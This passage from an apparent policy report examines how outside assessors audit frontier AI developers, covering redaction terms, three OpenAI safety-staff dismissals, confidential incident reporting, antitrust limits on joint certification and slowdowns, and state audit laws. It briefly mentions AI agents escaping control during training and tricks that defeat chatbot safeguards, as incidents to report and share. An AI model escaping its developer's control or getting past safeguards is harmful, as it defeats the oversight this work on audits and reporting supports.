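Under Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, the evaluator who reviews a developer's risk report would see the unredacted version. The evaluator couldn't copy, keep or disclose confidential information, but would otherwise generally be free to publish, including complaints about how the developer behaved during the review. That last right is valuable because it could deter developers from stalling or bullying evaluators. But the proposal's examples of confidential information include a model's architecture, cost and size, which can matter. If Larkfield tripled its spending on training while its safety budget stayed the same, an evaluator would want to report it. Publishing the ratio without the dollar figures might be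 an acceptable compromise.

OpenAI says that assessors should reach their own conclusions about its safeguards, and that developers may request redactions. Under its agreement with Apollo Research, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are close to Anthropic's proposal.

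The agreement is stricter about publishing what employees say. Apollo can't publish anything based on a discussion with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

There is a decent argument for this rule, since an employee may be mistaken or bear a grudge, and careful journalists also look for a second source. But some important facts exist in no document, such as a manager's spoken order to stop testing, and the rule lets the company keep their substance out of the report. A fairer rule would let an assessor publish, without names, what two employees said independently, alongside the company's denial.

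Anthropic's terms look better as written, but they come from a proposal for future laws, whereas OpenAI's apply to work that has begun. When Anthropic's own evaluators start to publish, readers will be able to compare what the two companies removed.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said that it had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures, and that some of the violations involved work with an outside evaluation organisation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The three were Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. A week later they published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives each person's version:

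- Korbak was the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He says that OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing company secrets.
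- Wang says that she was fired for opening an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for work, she says, and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

The letter also says that Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders say an investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the letter describes. They say the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that they are "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. OpenAI also told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once. It has not published details because it generally keeps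 employment matters private.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have serious evidence that it has good reason not to publish, and Wang's case doesn't seem to be about assessors. But a company that wanted to discourage contact with assessors could give the same explanation. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but METR was one of the four assessors OpenAI announced in November.

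The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. In a post that CNBC quoted, Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. An engineer who doesn't know which conversations with an auditor could get them fired will probably avoid talking to auditors at all.

Before the audit starts, Larkfield could reduce that fear by giving staff a written list of what they may tell the assessor and through which channel. Larkfield would not discipline staff for anything they said in good faith through that channel. If it suspected a leak, it would have to state the charge in writing and let someone outside the company review it. Anthropic's June proposal would ban retaliation against people who report concerns to the government or "other appropriate recipients". A law should name the company's assessor as one of these recipients.

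### Why pilots report their mistakes to NASA

People tell an organization more when it keeps what they say confidential. People in American aviation learned this after a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

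The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the following year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports. The system works like this:

1. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of something that went wrong.
2. NASA's analysts read it and may phone the person for more detail. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever can fix it, without naming the source.
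3. They send the part of the form with the person's name back as a receipt, and remove other identifying details.
4. They put the account in a database that anyone can search.

The FAA doesn't use these reports to punish people, except when they involve accidents or crimes. If it learns of an unintentional violation another way, a pilot who filed a report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. NASA has received more than two million reports.

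This arrangement hides who made the mistake but publishes what happened, so the public loses little. It can't produce grades, because reporting is voluntary and NASA warns that the number of reports doesn't show how common a problem is. An airline may have many reports because its pilots are more willing to file them.

Hiding the source of a report would be harder in an AI version. Thousands of pilots fly the same kind of aircraft, but only a handful of companies could report an agent that escaped during a huge training run. The body running the scheme might have to leave out technical details, or wait and combine several incidents into one warning.

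### What developers tell each other

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities in AI systems, threats from people trying to misuse or attack them, and worrying capabilities. If Anthropic discovers a trick that gets past the safeguards of most chatbots, for example, it can warn Google and OpenAI before it spreads. Such warnings could prevent the kind of failure that led to the TWA crash.

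Unlike NASA's arrangement, this one has developers share information confidentially with their competitors and gives the public no database to search. Secrecy is reasonable while an attack still works, but outsiders can't see how much the companies share or whether anyone acts on it. xAI wasn't a member when the Forum announced the agreement, so some of the developers that most needed a warning might not have got one. Competitors also have to avoid exchanging commercially sensitive facts, which limits what they can say about unreleased models.

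A neutral body could receive the same warnings, pass them to every developer, and publish a redacted account once the danger had passed. Anthropic's June proposal calls for something similar in one area, with official channels for developers to tell the government and each other about attempts to copy their models by training on the models' answers.

### One body or two

The Future of Life Institute publishes grades, so it can't promise secrecy. In its survey for the December 2025 index, it asked companies not to share confidential information because it planned to publish every answer in full (Future of Life Institute, *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic*, 2025). The nuclear industry's inspectors, by contrast, keep their grades private.

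A body that both grades developers and receives confidential reports from them would have trouble with incident reports. Suppose Larkfield and a rival each have ten near misses in a year. Larkfield reports nine in confidence and the rival reports two. If the grader counts reported incidents, the rival looks safer. If the grader promises to ignore them, Larkfield still has to trust that the nine reports won't influence an assessor choosing between a B and a C. To protect its grade, Larkfield would probably report only two the next year.

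Financial auditors have long based public conclusions on confidential evidence. They can do this because a company under audit has to open its files, whether or not it wants to. An assessor with a firm right of access to AI developers can therefore grade them on what it finds. A body that relies on developers to volunteer their failings needs to avoid grading them, and should preferably be a separate organisation with its own staff and records.

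Reporting an incident in confidence also shouldn't make it permanently secret. If Larkfield told the reporting body about an escaped agent and an auditor later found the same escape in the logs, the auditor should be free to publish it.

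## Keeping within antitrust law

Rival developers must talk to each other to share warnings, write a common standard or run a joint assessor, but antitrust law limits what they may agree on. A public dispute over those limits began in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies endorsed slower development.

### What section 1 bans

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must prove that separate companies made an agreement and that it unreasonably restrained competition. Larkfield, the imaginary developer, can therefore delay its own model for as long as it likes, but it takes on legal risk if it promises a rival that it will do so.

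Courts treat some agreements as unlawful outright, or "per se". These are mainly deals between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, and good motives are no defence. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". Suppose Larkfield and five rivals adopt a common biological-weapons test, and a start-up that failed it sues them. The case would go roughly like this:

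1. The start-up has to show that the test harmed competition, for example by raising prices across the market, and not just its own sales. Most plaintiffs fail here.
2. If it succeeds, the developers have to show a benefit to competition, such as giving customers a reliable way to compare models.
3. The start-up can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit, or that the harm outweighs it.

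A private plaintiff who wins collects three times its losses plus legal fees. The Justice Department can also prosecute the worst agreements, such as price-fixing, as crimes.

An outside body that grades developers on its own, as the Future of Life Institute does, runs little antitrust risk because it doesn't agree on a developer's grades with that developer's competitors. A body run by developers is riskier because its members may gain from failing a newcomer, and a court can treat the body's decision as an agreement among them.

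### How standards bodies got into trouble

Radiant Burners twice submitted a gas heater to the American Gas Association, whose laboratories tested appliances and issued a seal of approval, but the heater didn't get the seal. Radiant said its heater was as safe as the approved ones, the tests weren't objective, and competing manufacturers influenced the results. It also said that gas companies in the association refused to supply gas for unapproved heaters, which made its heater almost impossible to sell. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the Supreme Court held that such a joint refusal, if Radiant could prove it, would be unlawful outright. The association could still withhold its seal from a bad heater, as long as its members didn't also agree to cut off the buyers' gas.

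*ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982) arose from a letter about the boiler safety rules of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which most states had made law. Hydrolevel sold a new device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low, and it had just won a customer from the dominant manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the ASME committee responsible for the rules. The executive and the committee's chairman drafted a question to ASME about devices with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's, and ASME's staff passed it to the chairman to answer. The reply implied that such devices were dangerous, and McDonnell & Miller's salespeople showed it to customers.

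ASME gained nothing from the letter, but the Supreme Court held it liable because its volunteers had appeared to speak for it. An AI association would run the same risk if an engineer from one of Larkfield's rivals could rule on Larkfield's monitoring system in the association's name. It could avoid that risk by having staff with no ties to any developer check every official interpretation.

*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) was more reassuring for such bodies. About 100 office-supply shops owned a purchasing cooperative, which expelled one of them without notice, an explanation or a hearing. A lower court ruled the expulsion unlawful outright because the procedure was unfair. The Supreme Court disagreed, saying a court should do so only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something a shop needed to compete. An association could therefore expel Larkfield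 fairly safely if membership brought only a newsletter and a discount, but it would need to be much more careful if hospitals and banks refused to buy from non-members.

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a vote on a standard that competitors won by packing the meeting. Indian Head made plastic pipe for electrical wiring and proposed that the National Fire Protection Association allow it in the National Electrical Code, which many governments adopt as law. An expert panel approved the proposal, but steel-pipe makers then recruited 230 people to join the association, paid for them to attend the annual meeting, and told them how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

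Companies can generally lobby lawmakers together without antitrust risk, even for selfish reasons. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel electrical conduit, claimed the same freedom in setting the National Electrical Code because so many governments adopted it. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the association that wrote the code was a private body whose members had money at stake. The steel makers were liable even though they had followed the association's rules. If the largest developers could fill an AI standards meeting with their employees, a vote count would be poor evidence of agreement about safety.

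### Partial protection under the 2004 statute

Congress responded to the worry about triple damages with the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. The act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to a qualifying body's work on voluntary standards, including the use of those standards to certify products. A body that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of starting the work is liable only for actual losses. If a wrongly rejected developer lost $10 million, the body would owe $10 million instead of $30 million.

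To qualify, a body must work openly, balance the interests of those affected, decide by consensus, and offer due process and appeals. The statute wouldn't cover a few developers who wrote a standard in private. It also excludes price-fixing, dividing markets and needless exchanges of commercial information. It doesn't cover the companies that take part in a qualifying body's work, so McDonnell & Miller would still face triple damages today, even if ASME didn't.

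The statute amended the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which gives similar help to joint research. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that this act would only partly protect AI companies that agreed to slow down together.

### When competitors sit on a public board

States can restrict competition without breaking federal antitrust law, and private companies that carry out a state's policy can sometimes share this immunity. The Supreme Court limited the immunity in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). Practising dentists held six of the eight seats on the state's dental board. When people who weren't dentists began to whiten teeth at lower prices, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering them to stop. The Court held that the board had no immunity because the state didn't actively supervise it. A regulator controlled by people who compete in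 the market it regulates can be immune only if an official from outside the industry reviews the substance of its decisions and can overturn them.

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, requires the state to convene working groups on standards and procedures for AI auditors. The groups must include engineers from competing AI companies. The antitrust risk looks modest because the groups only advise and a state agency decides. It would grow if the engineers used the meetings to agree privately on something, such as when each company would release its next model. And if the agency adopted every recommendation without reviewing it, a court might reasonably question whether the agency had made the decision itself.

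### The European Union's guidance

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU's counterpart to section 1 of the Sherman Act, bans agreements that restrict competition but exempts some that benefit consumers. The European Commission can fine violators up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the Commission treats the requirements for obtaining a quality mark as a kind of standard. A standard will normally be lawful if anyone in the affected market can help to write it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can use it on fair terms. A standard that fails one of these conditions may still be lawful, depending on how the Commission assesses its effects. The Commission also warns against giving one body the exclusive right to test compliance, though high start-up costs can justify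 it for a while. So few assessors are qualified to evaluate AI developers that a scheme could easily end up with only one, and it should leave room for others to enter.

Members should also stay free to do better than the standard. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, although they had the technology to do it. AI developers would be making a similar agreement if a standard required ten safety tests and they all agreed not to run more.

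### Five arrangements, from safest to riskiest

The cases give fairly clear answers for some AI schemes and leave real doubt about others. The following answers are for the United States.

#### A non-profit publishes grades

Suppose a non-profit that takes no instructions from developers gives a developer, Larkfield, a D, and Larkfield loses customers. This is lawful under section 1 of the Sherman Act because each customer read the grade and decided alone, and nobody agreed to avoid Larkfield. It could be unlawful if Larkfield's rivals secretly chose the criteria, which is another reason for a grader to publish who funds and advises it.

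#### An association certifies to a voluntary standard

Larkfield's rivals form an association, write a standard and certify models that meet it. Larkfield applies and fails, but it can still sell its model and buyers can still choose it.

Courts have usually tolerated this. In 1988 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Consolidated Metal Products, which complained that the American Petroleum Institute had taken too long to certify its oil-well equipment. Buyers were still free to buy uncertified products. Larkfield would have a better case if it could show that the association changed the pass mark after seeing Larkfield's score, or failed it on a test that members' own models hadn't taken.

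#### Members refuse to deal with uncertified firms

Suppose the association includes the main cloud companies, and they all agree not to rent computers to a developer without the certificate. The agreement would resemble the one in *Radiant Burners*, with computing power in place of gas. A frontier developer can't train a model without computers, so a court might well condemn the agreement outright.

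Each cloud company can require a certificate in its own terms of service, so the members don't need to agree on a rule to pursue the respectable goal of keeping dangerous models off their machines. An insurer can do the same in its policies. Lawyers would still want each company to record its own reasons, because identical rules adopted a week after a meeting tend to look like an agreement.

#### An assessor passes release dates between rivals

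An assessor testing Larkfield's next model knows it will launch on 3 March. The assessor mentions the date at another client's office. That client had planned to rush out its own model in February, but now decides it can wait.

An assessor who once carelessly reveals a developer's launch date to a competitor breaches its contract, but probably hasn't joined an antitrust conspiracy. If both developers know that the assessor passes launch dates between them, and both plan around those dates, a court could infer an agreement among all three. Courts usually judge an exchange of information by its effects on competition, but an understanding to space out launches could be illegal whatever its effects. The assessor might be liable too. In 2015 the EU's highest court upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a consulting firm that had organised meetings for a cartel of plastic-additive makers, even though it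 sold no additives itself.

The danger is greater in AI than in most industries because assessors are scarce. METR, for instance, has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

#### Members hold back models until all are certified

Suppose six developers agree that none of them will release its next model until all six models have passed certification. Five pass in March and the last in June, so customers wait three months for five models that had already met the standard.

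A formal agreement to pause is the riskiest of the five. Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a court could treat it as a limit on output, which is normally unlawful outright. A version in which each developer contracts separately with the same auditor is easier to defend, but it is still vulnerable because one company's failure holds up another's product.

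A court might not let the developers argue that the delay made anyone safer. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a similar defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding because it said low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court called this a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks judges might be more receptive when the risk is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who never bought the product, but a company's lawyers would hesitate to risk years of litigation on that possibility.

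The developers' best argument is that a shared wait removes the reason to rush. If Larkfield gains nothing by finishing first, it can test more carefully. But the agreement also protects the slowest company from five better-prepared rivals, which a court would find hard to overlook. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to install anti-smog equipment only on dates that suited them all. The carmakers settled without admitting to the agreement.

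Each developer could instead announce, on its own, that it won't release uncertified models. This gives up the protection against racing, but it keeps uncertified models off the market without making any developer wait for a competitor. A law requiring certification before release would go further, and companies wouldn't be conspiring by obeying it.

### The slowdown lawsuit

The 2026 dispute is about something close to the last of these arrangements. On 12 September, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day.

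Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California. They argue that a coordinated slowdown makes subscriptions less valuable, according to the Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They trace the alleged agreement to a July statement in which senior employees of several companies described the pressure not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs don't object if each company slows down by its own choice.

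An agreement between developers may be hard to prove. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a lawsuit can't proceed on similar behaviour by competitors alone and must also allege facts that suggest an agreement. Chief executives who praise the same essay haven't necessarily promised each other anything. A shared release date or a common limit on training runs would be far better evidence. The July statement also called on governments to act, and companies are generally free to lobby for that together.

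The case is at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to leave it and take its part to private arbitration, but the plaintiffs opposed this (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November, the judge had refused to separate the company from the other defendants (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The case was then still a proposed class action, so the four subscribers didn't yet represent anyone else.

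### Whether developers need a waiver

In his essay, Amodei asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety rules but replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks.

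Officials were unenthusiastic about an antitrust exemption for AI companies. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and such an exemption, because the two together could shut out challengers. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* says he was giving a personal opinion. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller developer Cohere, also objected to a few large companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver.

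Altman and Amodei can both be right, because safety cooperation includes very different activities. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could normally share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that the same reasoning could apply to information about flaws in AI models, misuse and incidents, but not necessarily to release dates or the pace of development. Developers can therefore tell each other about a trick that defeats their filters, and probably don't need an exemption to write a common test. But Amodei has good reason to want legal cover for an agreement on how fast to advance.

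Companies can be unsure what antitrust law allows even for simple exchanges of information. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a report from April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure what they could lawfully tell each other about attempts to copy their models. The government had added to this uncertainty. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) recounts that the Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors at the very end of its term. The Justice Department and the FTC asked for views on a replacement in February 2026.

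New guidance would help, but it couldn't have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit. An agency can promise only that it won't sue. Judges may find its reasoning persuasive, but private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can still sue. Only Congress can take away their claims. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to copy American models, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

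In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. One said that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another objected to letting agencies weigh safety against competition, since that would open antitrust law to every other social goal. At least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination. The question was about slowdowns, but one of those who saw no need for an exemption thought a standards body could address safety under existing law.

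For standards and certification, the experts' majority view seems right. A broad exemption would remove the main check on developers who use a certificate to keep out a rival, the conduct that the plaintiffs in *Radiant Burners* and *Allied Tube* complained of. For limits on the pace of development, legislation would be better than a waiver, because someone accountable to voters, rather than the companies, would choose how slowly to go. Amodei has moved in this direction. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, his essay from November, outlines a law that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself.

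### Practical safeguards

If Larkfield and five rivals still want to run a certification scheme together, the most useful protection is to keep developers' employees away from decisions about particular companies. These employees can help write the standard, because they know the technology, but independent staff should apply it. No company, or group with the same interest, should have enough votes to block a change alone.

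The association should publish its criteria before anyone applies, open certification to non-members at the same price, and choose tests that a second laboratory could repeat. "The model refuses at least 95% of these 2,000 requests" is much easier to defend than "the model reflects responsible values". A company that fails should get written reasons and an appeal to people who took no part in the first decision and don't work for a competitor. Under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, the lack of an appeal doesn't automatically violate antitrust law, but a good appeal process can correct a mistake before the company sues.

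Meetings need a written agenda and an antitrust lawyer who works for the association, not for one of its members. The lawyer should stop any conversation about prices, customers, release dates or planned spending on training, and the minutes should record the interruption. The think tank CEI quotes a proposal for agency guidance that would deny protection to collaborations that exchange sensitive information they don't need. An association can apply the same test to itself. For example, members can agree on how to test for biological risks without knowing when Larkfield's next model will be ready.

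Raw data should go only to the assessor, which would give members combined figures. If only two companies contribute, each can find the other's figure by subtracting its own from the total. Healthcare guidance that the agencies withdrew in 2023 is still a rough guide to what is safe. It protected surveys run by a third party if the data were more than three months old, at least five companies contributed, and none supplied more than a quarter of the total. Six frontier developers would meet the five-company minimum, but one very large company could easily have more than a quarter of their combined computing power. Percentages that count every company equally would be safer to publish.

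The association can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. It would submit the draft standard, the voting rules and the plan for handling data, and the department would say whether it currently intends to challenge them. In 2014 the department issued a favourable letter to CyberPoint, which wanted to run a platform for sharing information about cyberattacks. The department reviews only proposed conduct, so members should apply before they sign anything.

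Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust work, said in September that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that none had asked for one at the time.

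## Legal force: required audits, licensed assessors and liability

Developers can't safely agree among themselves to shut out a company that refuses an audit, but a legislature can require all of them to be audited. Illinois was the first American state to do this. California chose to vet auditors without requiring developers to use them, while New York passed an audit requirement and later removed it.

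| Measure | Must a developer have an outside assessment? | Who approves the assessor? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Yes, every year | Nobody | Law; audits start in January 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Nobody | Law; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 813 | No | A state agency designates IVOs | Law; procedures due by 1 January 2028 |
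| California AB 1405 | No | The same agency registers auditors | Law; registry due by 1 January 2029 |
| Great American AI Act | Yes, twice a year | A federal centre licenses IVOs | Discussion draft, published in June 2026 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Yes for the riskiest models, with exceptions | Nobody | Voluntary code, published in July 2025 |

### The Illinois audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires audits only of "large frontier developers". These companies use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The law covers catastrophic risks, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model helping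 someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, is large enough to qualify. From 1 January 2028 it would have to do the following each year:

1. Larkfield hires an auditor that can show it is competent, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
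2. Larkfield gives the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. It may make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking.
3. The auditor reports whether Larkfield substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls in detail. The report also has to describe the methods and evidence, name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and carry the lead auditor's signature.
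4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Larkfield publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that the law requires it to withhold. It has to explain what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

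The redacted copy is valuable because a summary alone could easily leave out the auditor's doubts. Officials can ask for the report, but the Act lets Larkfield make the same redactions in their copy, so they may not see much more than the public does.

The audit required by the Illinois Act checks compliance only with the section on safety frameworks, reports on new models, summaries of the risks from internal use, and false statements. It doesn't have to cover the separate sections that require developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit as a check on compliance with the whole Act, which is broader than the text requires.

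The most useful requirement is that developers comply with their own frameworks. If Larkfield promises to test a model for biological-weapons risks before employees use it and then skips the test, it has broken Illinois law, and the auditor must report the failure if it is material. But Larkfield decides how demanding its promises are. The Act lists ten subjects that a framework must address, such as how the company sets its danger thresholds, but does not set any thresholds itself.

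The Act gives the auditor access to "materials" but doesn't expressly grant a right to interview staff or query models. Its whistleblower section protects employees who report problems to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list the auditor. An engineer who told the auditor about a secret model might therefore have less protection than one who told the attorney general.

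The state's emergency management agency can fine a developer $1,000 a day for not filing a required yearly statement of its owners and contacts, but only the attorney general can seek a penalty for missing an audit or violating its framework. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Since a moderately thorough audit would cost $1 million or more, a company could skip its first audit and pay a fine no larger than the auditor's bill. The embarrassment of being caught would deter most well-known companies much more than the fine. The Act also sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

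Latham & Watkins expects qualified auditors to be scarce, because accounting firms may know too little about AI safety and AI researchers may never have done a formal audit. The ban on financial interests could reduce their number further, depending on how the state interprets it. The ban clearly covers an auditor that owns shares in Larkfield, but it is less clear whether it covers a consulting firm that earns money by helping customers adopt Larkfield's models, as Accenture does with Anthropic's.

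The European Union has stricter rules for the audits that its Digital Services Act requires of very large online platforms. An auditor may not sell the platform related services in the 12 months before or after the audit, and must step down after ten years. Illinois could copy these rules before its first audits begin.

### The audit that New York removed

The RAISE Act included an annual audit requirement when New York's governor signed it in December 2025. That version would have required developers to publish a redacted report and send it to the state's homeland security division, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But the governor had negotiated changes with legislators, and the resulting amended law of March 2026 has no audit requirement.

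Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that this brought New York into line with California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which doesn't require audits either. The amendment also removed a ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers still have to say how far outsiders were involved in assessing their models, but they don't have to involve any.

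In California, too, an earlier version of the 2025 law required annual audits, as did early versions of several bills on chatbots and health care. The state still had no audit requirement for AI by July 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Industry groups had argued that nobody had settled who was qualified to do the audits or what standards they should follow. California's two new laws try to address that objection first.

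### California's approved auditors

SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide how it will choose independent verification organizations (IVOs). By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish its application requirements and criteria, and have procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation.

An IVO has to employ or engage people with enough technical expertise, and the company it assesses can't control it. It may charge that company reasonable market rates, but the fee can't depend on the findings. Each year it has to send the agency and the legislature a summary of its methods and report any change in its funding that bears on its independence. It can redact the same kinds of material as a developer in Illinois, but has to explain the redactions.

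The law doesn't require any developer to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), and an audit has only a modest effect in court. If a family sues Larkfield over harm from its model, an audit that followed one of the standards identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Larkfield can tell the jury about the audit, and the family can argue that it was shallow or that the auditor never saw the version that caused the harm.

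*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, calls the law a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments. The law creates a list of approved assessors but assigns them no specific tasks. It could still become important. Insurers or government buyers could ask for an IVO's report, and a later law could require one using the existing system for approving assessors.

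#### What became of AB 1405

AB 1405 is a companion law on auditors' conduct. A committee shelved it in August 2025, but legislators revived it and the governor approved it on the same day as SB 813. The final terms, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), give the agency until 1 January 2029 to open a public registry. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit without registering. Covered audits check the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so the law might well not apply to a voluntary test of a model's hacking ability.

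Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. Auditors may not audit a company if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement, and may not look for a job there during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months after the audit before working for the company. The final rule is weaker, since an auditor can write a favourable report and apply for a job at the company as soon as the audit ends.

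### How SB 813 lost its shield

The first version of SB 813 offered developers far more legal protection. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the attorney general would have approved private certifiers. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, its certificate would have been a complete defence in court unless the defendant had caused the harm intentionally.

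The bill then changed several times:

- In April 2025, after the committee objected, the author replaced the defence with a "rebuttable presumption" that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. The injured person could overcome it with evidence.
- In May 2025 another committee held the bill back, and it went no further that year.
- In January 2026 it returned with a state commission in place of the attorney general. The Senate's analysis lists no protection from lawsuits among its provisions.
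- In July 2026 the author agreed to add the sentence that makes an audit relevant but not conclusive.
- By the time the governor signed it, the commission was gone, and so was any mention of certifying models.

Industry groups criticized the bill both with and without the shield. In 2025 the trade association TechNet wanted California to rely on established standards bodies and worried that the certifiers would exclude industry's views. In January 2026 it complained that the new version lacked "clear incentives". The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The Chamber's objection was fair, and the final law addresses it by having the agency draw on existing standards and convene working groups, though the groups include engineers from competing companies.

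### Washington, Brussels and other states

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would go further than Illinois. The Assembly committee's analysis describes a federal centre that would license IVOs, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and refer violations to the US attorney general. Each large frontier developer would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year.

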